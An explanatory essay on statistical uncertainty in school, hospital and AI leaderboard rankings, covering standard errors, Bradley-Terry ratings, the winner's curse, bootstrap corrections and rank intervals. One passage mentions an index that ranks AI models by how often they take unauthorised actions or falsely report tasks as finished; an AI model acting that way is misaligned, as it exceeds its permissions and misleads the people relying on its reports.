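# Should AI leaderboards rank models at all? Uncertainty in comparative rankings

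## League tables and leaderboards: what is ranked, and from what data

A comparative ranking is a list that puts similar things in order of a measured result. Newspapers rank schools by exam marks, health authorities rank hospitals by the share of patients who die after an operation, and several websites now rank AI models by how well they answer questions, write code or please their users. A ranking of institutions is usually called a league table, after the tables in football, and a ranking of AI models is called a leaderboard. Statisticians call each entry a unit and its measured result a score.

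Every such list is based on a sample. A school's average comes from one year's pupils, a hospital's death rate comes from the patients who happened to arrive, and a model's score comes from a few dozen or a few thousand of the possible tasks. A different sample would have given slightly different scores and, where scores are close, a different order. The ranks alone don't show how large the gaps between scores are.

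Governments began publishing league tables in the late twentieth century. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) describes the simplest method for schools, which is to average the marks of each school's pupils and rank the schools by those averages. Hospital tables use the same method with deaths or complications in place of marks. Compilers of university tables combine several measures, such as reputation and research output, into one weighted index.

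Raw averages make a school look better if it recruits strong pupils and a hospital look worse if it admits very sick patients. Statisticians therefore adjust the scores for intake, and Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter showed how in 1996. Even after adjustment, much of the order is uncertain. Goldstein reprints a chart of 266 English schools, with a median year group of 190 pupils, ranked by adjusted exam results with a margin of error around each. For about half the schools, that margin includes the average of all schools, so the data do not show whether they are better or worse than average.

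### The share of tasks passed

The simplest AI leaderboards rank models by their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. A model's score is the share of tasks it passes. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands at a computer terminal. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many companies, published results on 27 October in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 63% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 59%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 58%. The benchmark still counted toward the firm's main index in late November.

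An invented case with rounder numbers helps in judging gaps of that size. Two models attempt the same 500 tasks. Model A passes 395 of them, or 79%, and model B passes 390, or 78%. What a buyer wants to know is each model's true performance: the share it would pass across all the tasks of that kind, of which these 500 are a sample. The score is only an estimate of that share. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, depends on the share passed, p, and the number of tasks, n:

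standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.79 × 0.21 / 500 ) ≈ 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points for A and nearly the same for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from 75.4% to 82.6%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times with fresh samples of tasks, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. The formula works well for large benchmarks and poorly for very small ones.

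Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they mostly extend them one standard error in each direction. Bars of that length contain the true value about 68% of the time, but viewers tend to assume it is almost certain to lie within them.

The intervals for A and B overlap almost completely, but comparing them ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both pass or both fail have no bearing on which model is better. Suppose both pass 362 tasks and both fail 77. Of the remaining 61, only A passes 33 and only B passes 28. A therefore leads by five tasks, but a fair coin tossed 61 times would produce a split at least this uneven about six times in ten.

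The paired standard error uses only these disagreements. With b tasks that A alone passes and c that B alone passes,

standard error of the gap = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n = √( 61 − 25/500 ) / 500 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. Had the models attempted two separate sets of 500 tasks, the figure would have been 2.6, so pairing is a large gain that costs nothing. It does not rescue the ranking. The 95% interval for A's lead of 1 point stretches from about −2 to +4, and B may well be the better model. At the same rate of disagreement, a benchmark would need some 4,700 tasks before a gap of 1 point stood clear of chance.

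Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's 4-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 amounts to about three tasks. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, which averages out some of a model's inconsistency but not the luck of which 70 tasks the benchmark contains. The standard error of the 63% score is between 3.3 and 5.8 points, depending on how often the three attempts at a task agree. The paired calculation might narrow that, but it needs task-by-task results, which the percentages don't include.

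### Ratings from votes

Much of what people ask of a chatbot can't be checked against an answer key, so some leaderboards rely on votes. The best known is Arena, which the research organisation LMSYS started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one, declares a draw or rejects both. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena's *FAQ* states that votes from these comparisons do not affect the ranking.

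To get from votes to an order, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians proposed in 1952 for contests between two sides. Each model has a rating, r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two models with equal ratings each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and the difference between their ratings is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If B beats C by the same margin, the formula puts A about 0.81 ahead of C and predicts that A would win 69 of 100 votes against C, even if no visitor ever compared the two. One list can therefore rank hundreds of models even though visitors have seldom compared most pairs. The formula assumes that a single number captures a model's strength against every opponent.

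Real votes never fit such a scheme exactly, so a computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. As in the exam case, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's true score, which could be known only from an endless supply of votes, from an estimate with a confidence interval.

Rankings also depend on the formula. Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued for a method in which the order of the votes makes no difference, partly because a released model, unlike a chess player, mostly stays the same. Researchers at the University of Michigan later fed the same votes into four rating methods and got different rankings. According to Michigan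 Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Bradley-Terry did well only when every model had a similar number of comparisons; with uneven numbers, a new model could look stronger than it was. The ranking code released by LMArena, as the company was then called, includes a reweighting step for models with few votes.

The supply of votes also changes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into blind comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula to account for each bias.

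On 22 November 2026, the main text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and its Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,520. Arena calculates these scores by multiplying Bradley-Terry ratings by 400 and adding 1,000, to match the range of chess ratings. As in chess, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so Carbon's 7-point lead gives it a 51% chance of winning a vote against Argon. Carbon is 34 points ahead of the fifteenth model, which gives it about a 55% chance of winning a vote between them. Arena gives each of these models its own rank and reports ties separately, as a range of ranks.

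Nine million votes average about 43,000 per model, though a recently added model will have far fewer. If the opponents' ratings are treated as known and the contests as even, a rough calculation gives a standard error of just under 2 points for a model with 43,000 votes and about 6 points for one with 3,000. A 7-point lead could therefore be solid or could be luck, depending on the number of votes, which the rank does not show. In the leaderboard's software and IT services section, Arena (2026) had Carbon first by one point, 1,549 to 1,548, on about 3.1 million votes.

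### Composite indices

A composite index averages several benchmarks into one number, much as university tables do. On 8 November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Decision Index, which scores models on whether they answer correctly and whether their stated confidence is justified. The index has six parts, with weights from 10% to 30%. The top three models scored 73, 73 and 72.

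The firm's broader Intelligence Index has nine parts in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Some parts are pass rates. Another is a rating from head-to-head comparisons judged by AI models. The firm converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. When version 5 came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Opus led on three of the nine parts, and five other models led on the remaining six.

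A composite score carries the chance error of all its parts. It also depends on which parts the compilers choose and how they weight them, and adding more tasks does not remove that dependence. In the old version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weights model (one meant for anyone to download) trailed the leader by 3 points. In version 5, the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed by 12 points and had not yet been released for download, while the best models that people could already download trailed by 26. A confidence interval can cover the chance error, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a lower and an upper limit for each model in its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such intervals treat the choice of parts and weights as fixed.

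Composites also show that AI leaderboards rank models at particular settings rather than models as a whole. Developers let users set how much effort a model spends on a task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point gap is far wider than the 3 points between the top three models, all of which ran at maximum effort.

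### How often benchmark papers report chance error

The calculations for the 500-task case take only a few lines, but most researchers who publish benchmarks don't report anything similar. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and found that 16.0% of them, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Papers that gave only an error bar were included in that count.

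The review began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model screened out most of the rest, and 29 experts read what remained. Most papers had only one expert reader. Two experts read 46 of the papers, and their agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The data therefore don't support a figure more precise than "about one in six." The figure excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it predates the error bars that Arawjo has lately seen in company announcements.

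The standard error formula treats the tasks in a benchmark as random draws from a larger pool. In the same review, only 17.1% of the papers used random sampling for any of their tasks, and many used whatever existing dataset was available. For benchmarks built without random sampling, the standard error still gives a useful idea of how much scores would vary with similar tasks, but the larger pool is partly hypothetical.

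### What people use the tables for

How much the uncertainty in a ranking matters depends on how people use the ranking. They often use it to choose a single model or school. A company that wants a chatbot needs one model, and it loses almost nothing if it picks the second best of two near-equals. It may gain more by comparing prices. In Arena's November table, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 29 points below the leader, which means it would lose about 54 of 100 votes against that model, but it cost roughly a fifth as much per task. Parents choosing a school have a harder problem because they need to know how it will perform several years from now, when their child sits the exams. Goldstein reports that the extra uncertainty in predicting this makes it very difficult to tell schools apart.

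An inspector uses the same data to decide where to look. The exact order hardly matters, because the inspector only needs to find units far enough from the rest to justify a visit, and a false alarm wastes some time. The list also doesn't have to be published. Goldstein describes private "intelligence systems", which show rankings only to the institutions and those who monitor them, and argues that these systems give institutions less reason to game the measure.

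Rankings need the strongest data when they are used to hold the ranked units to account. Governments have used published tables to judge schools, hospitals and police forces and to allocate money among them, so an error in the order affects the institution and its staff. AI companies are beginning to face similar comparisons. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions or falsely report a task as finished while working for real users. If a model drops a place on such a list because 61 disputed cases split 33 to 28, its developer has good grounds to object.

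## How chance errors change the order and inflate the top score

Before models are ranked, any single score is as likely to be too high as too low. But good luck helps a model reach the top of the list, so the scores there tend to be too high. Scores at the bottom tend to be too low for the same reason.

### Small samples at both ends of the table

Chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far they typically lie from their average, then for the average of n results

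standard error = σ / √n

A school therefore needs four times as many pupils to halve the chance error in its average. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) collects cases of people who went wrong because they didn't know this rule. The US counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer and those with the highest are both mostly rural and lie in the Midwest, the South and the West, often next door to each other. Counties in both groups have small populations, and in a county of 100 people, one death is enough to move it from the lowest group to the highest. Someone who looked only at the lowest group might mistakenly conclude that country life protects people from kidney cancer.

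Wainer and a colleague found the same pattern among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 schools with the highest fifth-grade reading scores were among the 50 smallest (3% of the total), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest. According to Wainer, the high-scoring small schools were part of the case for splitting large American schools into small ones, a policy that the Gates Foundation and others funded. The foundation moved away from it in 2005.

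The clearest figures come from North Carolina, which from 1997 honoured the 25 schools whose pupils had improved most over the year. Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, sorted 840 of the state's elementary schools by size and counted the winners over four years. Among the smallest tenth of schools, 27.7% won at least once, compared with 1.2% of the largest tenth. Average improvement did not differ significantly between small and large schools, but its variance was more than four times as large among the smallest schools as among the largest. The state also sent assistance teams to schools with very poor results, and all but one of the elementary schools that got a team were in the smaller 40%.

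This problem arises on leaderboards based on people's votes, but not within a single AI benchmark, where every model attempts the same number of tasks. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company lists a model only once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. A rough calculation gives a standard error of about 11 points at 1,000 votes and just under 2 points at 43,000. Among closely matched models, newcomers will therefore rank at the top and at the bottom more often than their quality warrants.

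### Drifting back toward the average

A school that came first partly through luck can't count on the same luck next year. Its next score will probably be closer to the average even if nothing about the school has changed, and statisticians call this regression to the mean. If scores are equally spread out in both years, and r is the correlation between them (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation), the best simple guess is

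next score ≈ average + r × (this score − average)

In Kane and Staiger's data, the correlation (r) between one year's results and the next was 0.77 for schools' fourth-grade maths scores and 0.41 for pupils' gains during the year. A school 10 points above average in scores could therefore expect to be 7.7 points above average a year later, compared with only 4.1 points for a school that was 10 points above average in gains. Part of the fall is real, since teachers leave and schools change. Kane and Staiger estimated that temporary influences accounted for about 13% of the variation in scores and 39% of the variation in gains.

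Changes from one year to the next are even less reliable. If scores were pure noise, the correlation between this year's change and next year's would be −0.5, because a lucky year in the middle produces first a rise and then a fall. Kane and Staiger found −0.37 for scores and −0.45 for gains, which implies that 74% and 90% of the variation in yearly changes was temporary. Provincetown, where only 22 pupils had taken the test, was the most improved district when Massachusetts published its results in November 1999, and the Boston Globe ran a long article on how the district had changed its teaching.

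Early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made this mistake by requiring every school to improve every year or face sanctions. In North Carolina, the share of pupils who were proficient in maths had risen from 55% to 70% in five years, a record other states envied. Yet fewer than 2% of its schools had improved in both maths and reading in each of those years, so the rest would have failed the requirement at least once. Legislators rewrote the rule after seeing an analysis of this kind.

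Larger samples don't remove every temporary influence on scores, because some affect a whole school at once. Kane and Staiger mention a severe flu season and a dog barking in the playground on test day. Regression to the mean also makes remedies look more effective than they are. If a state sends help to its lowest scorers, many of them will improve the following year whether or not the help worked.

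AI benchmarks rarely include a second test on new tasks. Developers test their models on a fixed set of tasks, and running the same tasks again doesn't remove any luck a model had in which tasks the benchmark contains. That luck shows only when someone tests the model on different tasks.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose that ten models are equally good, and that each would pass 79% of all the tasks of some kind. Each takes its own separate test of 500 tasks, so the chance errors in their scores are independent, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The leaderboard puts the highest score first, and on average that score is

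true performance + c × standard error = 79 + 1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 81.8

or 2.8 points too high. The multiplier c is the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It depends on the number of models and rises ever more slowly: 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these values from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who gave the problem that name. The more common name, the winner's curse, goes back to auctions of oil leases, where the company that overestimated a field most was likely to win it.

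This can happen even when the models are not equally good. Compare the model with the top score to the model that is truly best (they may be the same one). The top scorer's score is at least as high as the best model's score, and its true performance is no higher. So the top scorer's score exceeds its true performance by at least as much as the best model's score exceeds its own. But the best model's score is right on average, because we chose that model by its true performance and not by its score. The top score is therefore too high on average, or at best correct.

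The top score is less inflated when the models' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three alternatives. If their true values are one standard error apart, the top score is too high by 0.54 standard errors, and the top scorer is the best alternative 73% of the time. At two standard errors apart, the excess falls to 0.21 and the best alternative comes first 92% of the time. A simulation error had led the original paper to report 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the winner's curse persists across wider gaps than Smith and Winkler first thought.

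Sharing the same tasks also helps. If a benchmark happens to contain easy tasks, every model's score goes up together, and that common error has no effect on who wins. When the errors of equally good models have a correlation of ρ with one another, the excess becomes

c × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The two models in the earlier 500-task example disagreed on 61 tasks, which implies a correlation of about 0.64. If ten equally good models were correlated that strongly, the top score would be about 1.7 points too high instead of 2.8.

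### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Nobody knows the true performances on a real leaderboard, so Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from the results ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"). Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects. Each of the 173 entries, which they call models, combines a language model with the agent software that runs it.

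They use a bootstrap, a method that treats the data in hand as a stand-in for the larger pool they came from. A computer draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and takes every model's result on each of them, which preserves the correlation between models. It then ranks the models on this shorter test and compares the winner's score there with the same model's score on all 500 tasks. The difference is the luck of that draw. After 5,000 draws, the correction for rank k is

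correction = √(m / N) × average of (score in the draw − score on the full benchmark)

where each draw contributes the scores of whichever model ranked k-th in it. Here m is 268 and N is 500. The square root, about 0.73, scales the result down because a shorter test is noisier than the full one.

The usual bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. It works poorly for near-ties because it treats the observed gaps between models as real, although some are due to chance. Drawing fewer tasks makes the chance errors larger, so small gaps count for less, but drawing too few blurs real differences. Xu and colleagues chose to draw N to the power of 0.9 tasks before they looked at the results. Every smaller exponent they tried, down to 0.4, gave a larger correction for first place.

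In the snapshot of 27 February 2026, two models shared first place with 79.2%, both built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The correction is 1.12 points for first place and less for second. Because the models tied, each gets the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, which lowers their scores to 78.3%. The correction applies to a position on the list, so it doesn't show which model was lucky.

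Xu and colleagues use the same draws to build what they call a rank probability matrix. Each row is a model, each column is a rank, and each cell gives the share of draws in which that model took that rank. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also compute a simple rank interval from each row, the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of the draws. It runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 5 to 21 for the two models tied for ninth.

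They then group the models into tiers. Starting from the top, they add a model to the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the models already there. Otherwise the model starts a new tier. Tied models always stay together. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier contains 13 models whose intervals all include rank 6, and the list of 173 models reduces to 15 tiers. Xu and colleagues combine the corrections, the matrix, the intervals and the tiers in a report called RULER, which they want leaderboards to publish beside the usual ranking.

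They also found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and that seven of the 13 increases were smaller than the 0.90 points of estimated inflation. This comparison is rough, because the previous record was inflated too and some of the inflation cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Comparing the new leader with the old one task by task would be a better test, but it still wouldn't show that the small increases were more than chance. An increase of 0.8 points is four tasks. Even if the new leader passed four tasks that the old one failed, and the two models agreed on all the others, the result would be weak evidence. When two equally good models disagree on four tasks, all four favor the same model one time in eight.

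Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks from five families. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, the top tier held more than one model. Seven of the 14 appear below.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Corrected (%) | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (requests from users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
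| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software) | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom also has few tasks, but one model is so far ahead that chance had little effect on which model ranked first.

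### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues checked the method by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the models on one half and scored the winner on the other, where the luck that helped it win no longer counted. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner scored an average of 2.38 points higher on the first half than on the second. This gap is regression to the mean, made somewhat larger by the shorter tests. The correction reduced it to 0.73 points on average, but left 3.2 points of inflation on LiveBench's instruction-following test and subtracted 1.6 points too many on Tau2 Airline.

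A second check used 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where every model's true performance was known. The winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. The usual bootstrap left the score 0.46 points too high, and a simple form of shrinkage, which moves scores toward the group average, left it 1.10 points too high. A correction based on split halves left it only 0.06 points too high, but its results varied more from one benchmark to the next. None of these methods removes the chance error in an individual score, and the typical error in the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

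The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool. But SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 projects, and a model that handles one project's code well may do well on all of that project's tasks. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same project vary together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to 4. They treat that run as a stress test because there are only 12 projects to vary. The tier also grows to 29 models if the interval covers 99% of each model's row instead of 80%, so the count of 13 is less reliable than the correction.

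The mathematical guarantee also relies on the simplifying assumption that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. When one model is clearly ahead, the method subtracts too much from its score. In a simulated contest between two models with true pass rates of 50% and 60%, the winner's score was too high by less than 0.01 points, but the correction subtracted 0.18 points. The method also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, although a second run might have produced different ones.

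The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the winner's expected inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

The selection described so far happens when the leaderboard sorts developers' submissions. A developer can add another round by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score. The same formula applies, but c now depends on the number of versions.

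Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers were doing this on Arena. They collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested just before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals.

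In March 2025 they also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals, each about 20 points either side, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer free to publish only the higher score would have gained 17 points and four places from that noise without improving the model.

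How much a developer gains depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these figures resulted from an arbitrary choice of how widely the simulated variants were spread. It estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives a similar result. With a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes and a c of 2.25 for 50 variants, the best of 50 identical models would score 13 or 14 points too high, and the best of 27 would score about 12 points too high. These errors are much smaller than 100 points but larger than the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's November table.

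Arena's stronger argument is that the boost fades. A model keeps receiving votes after its public release, and nobody has selected these new votes for being favourable. If the 3,000 early votes stay in the calculation and 40,000 new ones join them, an 11-point boost shrinks to less than 1 point. Arena also points out that choosing the best variant is sensible for a developer. Variants usually differ in quality, and the part of the gain that reflects real quality will last.

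Collecting new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to the site. Developers get users' requests as well as scores from private tests, and Singh and colleagues trained a model on such data. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the result may not carry over to human voters because ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses an AI judge.

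Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant tested, with no retractions, and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena did neither. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its system had room for, and promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The April 2026 policy is broader. Any model that a developer tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" score until it has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many that is. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of Arena's policy, keeps this rule and still allows multiple variants.

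The label deals with luck in the early votes if readers notice it and there are many fresh votes, but it doesn't show how many variants were tested. Arena reports the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, so a reader who sees a new model in first place can't tell whether it was the only version its developer tried or the best of 27.

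## Putting an interval around a rank

A model's rank depends on every other model's true performance as well as its own, so its standard error alone can't show how uncertain its rank is. Statisticians have several ways to calculate a rank interval, which is the range of ranks for a model that are consistent with the data. These methods are designed for different questions and can produce quite different ranges from the same data.

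### Simulating the table many times

The easiest method to picture is to simulate the table thousands of times. *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) explains it with three invented clinics. Clinic A succeeds in 4% of its treatments (95% confidence interval 3–5%), B in 5% (3–7%) and C in 6% (3–10%). For each clinic, a computer draws a plausible true rate from a bell curve around the observed rate, then ranks the three draws. The first round produced 4.69% for A, 6.36% for B and 7.85% for C, which put C on top. The next round put B on top and C in the middle.

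C came first in 70% of the 10,000 rounds, B in 21% and A in 9%. To get a clinic's 95% rank interval, Marshall and Spiegelhalter sort its 10,000 simulated ranks and cut off 250 at each end. Clinic A came last in 74% of the rounds and first in 9%, so its interval covers all three ranks.

They then applied the method to 52 British fertility clinics, which had started 25,730 treatments in the year to March 1995. After adjustment for differences between patients, such as age, the share of treatments that led to a live birth ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%. Chance does not explain a spread that wide, and 18 clinics had confidence intervals that excluded the national average. Yet only one clinic, King's College Hospital, had a rank interval entirely within the bottom quarter of the table, and only five had one entirely within the top quarter. King's had a rate of 8.6% from 1,453 treatments. The clinics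 with lower rates had all carried out far fewer treatments, so their ranks were less certain. Southmead General had the sixth-highest rate, 21.5%, but from only 82 treatments, and its rank interval reached into the bottom half.

Even a large sample didn't give precise ranks in the middle of the table. Bourne Hall, with a rate of 14.1% from 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, and the interval for its rank ran from 15th to 36th. The standard error of its rate was only about 1 percentage point, but nine other clinics had rates within 1 point of Bourne Hall's.

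Ranks also exaggerated change. Sheffield Fertility Centre fell 22 places in a year because its rate dropped by 4.2 points, which could easily have happened by chance. Only five of the 47 clinics with results for both years had a change that was statistically significant at the 5% level. Still, the order was far from random, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two years' ranks.

Like the usual bootstrap, this method treats the observed gaps between scores as real, so it works poorly for near-ties. Suppose 50 models are almost equally good, and one is slightly better than the rest. Because of chance, that model usually won't get the top score. If it scores in the middle, a rough calculation gives it a simulated 95% interval from about 4th to 47th, which is wide but still excludes its true rank of 1st.

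Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, tested bootstrap intervals on artificial leaderboards. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. An interval counted as correct only if it included every place that the tied models shared. Intervals built from pairwise tests met this demanding standard 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the bootstrap's errors with ties by using shorter draws.

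### Comparing score intervals

Arena starts from the confidence intervals around its models' scores. Arena calls its rank interval a "rank spread" and calculates the two ends by counting:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

LMArena introduced the formula with an example of five models, A to E, in which C has the third-highest score. Only A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best rank is 2. The intervals of A, B, D and E all reach above the bottom of C's, so its worst rank is 5. C would hold its best rank if it were as good as its interval allows and every rival were as bad as its own allows, and its worst rank in the reverse case.

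Previously the site published only the best rank. This favoured models with few votes, because their wide intervals easily overlapped the leader's. A new model could share first place just because its score was still uncertain.

LMArena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but that can be wrong. Suppose model X has a score interval of 1,500 to 1,510, model Y has one of 1,480 to 1,490, and a newcomer, Z, has one of 1,470 to 1,520. X is clearly ahead of Y. But Z could be above both, between them or below both, so X's rank spread is 1 to 2 and Y's is 2 to 3. Because both spreads include 2, LMArena would call X and Y tied.

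Overlap between the score intervals themselves is also a poor test of whether two units differ. Take two independent scores of 10 and 13, each with a standard error of 1. Their 95% intervals run from 8.04 to 11.96 and from 11.04 to 14.96, so they overlap. But the standard error of the gap is

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 5.8. It excludes zero, so the difference is significant. If the two units were equally good, a gap this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

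The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two standard errors, as if both scores always erred in opposite directions. Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019), in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, prove that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but if they do overlap, it may or may not be. In their example with real data, workers in Colorado took an average of 24.51 minutes to get to work in 2011 and workers in Michigan took 24.11. The two 90% intervals overlap, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes.

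Checking whether intervals overlap is even less sensitive when models attempt the same tasks. In the earlier example with 500 tasks, a paired test can detect a gap of about 3 points, but the two models' separate intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 7 points.

Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, proposed drawing shorter intervals, so that readers could compare any two units by eye. For two independent scores with standard errors s₁ and s₂, each bar should extend z standard errors either side, where

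z × (s₁ + s₂) = 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

If the standard errors are equal, z is 1.96 / √2, or about 1.39. In the example above, the lower bar now ends at 11.39 and the upper one starts at 11.61, so the bars no longer overlap, which is consistent with the test result.

Unequal standard errors require a higher z, up to 1.96 in the extreme case, but a chart of many units needs one value for all of them. Goldstein and Healy choose the value that gives the desired error rate on average across all pairs. Wright and colleagues calculated this value for three states with a target of 10%. The error rates for the three pairs were 8.0%, 10.7% and 11.9%.

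These bars suit a reader who wants to make one comparison. A chart of the 50 states and Washington, DC contains 1,275 pairs. If all 51 places were equal and the average error rate were 5%, someone who checked every pair would find about 64 false differences. Readers may also mistake the bars for 95% intervals, although a bar of 1.39 standard errors contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Wright and colleagues suggest drawing both the bar and the 95% interval on one line, with small cross-bars to mark the shorter one.

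### Counting pairwise tests

A more reliable way to get a rank interval is to test the gaps directly. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, compare a unit with each of the others and count the clear results:

best rank = 1 + number of units significantly better

worst rank = number of units in the table − number significantly worse

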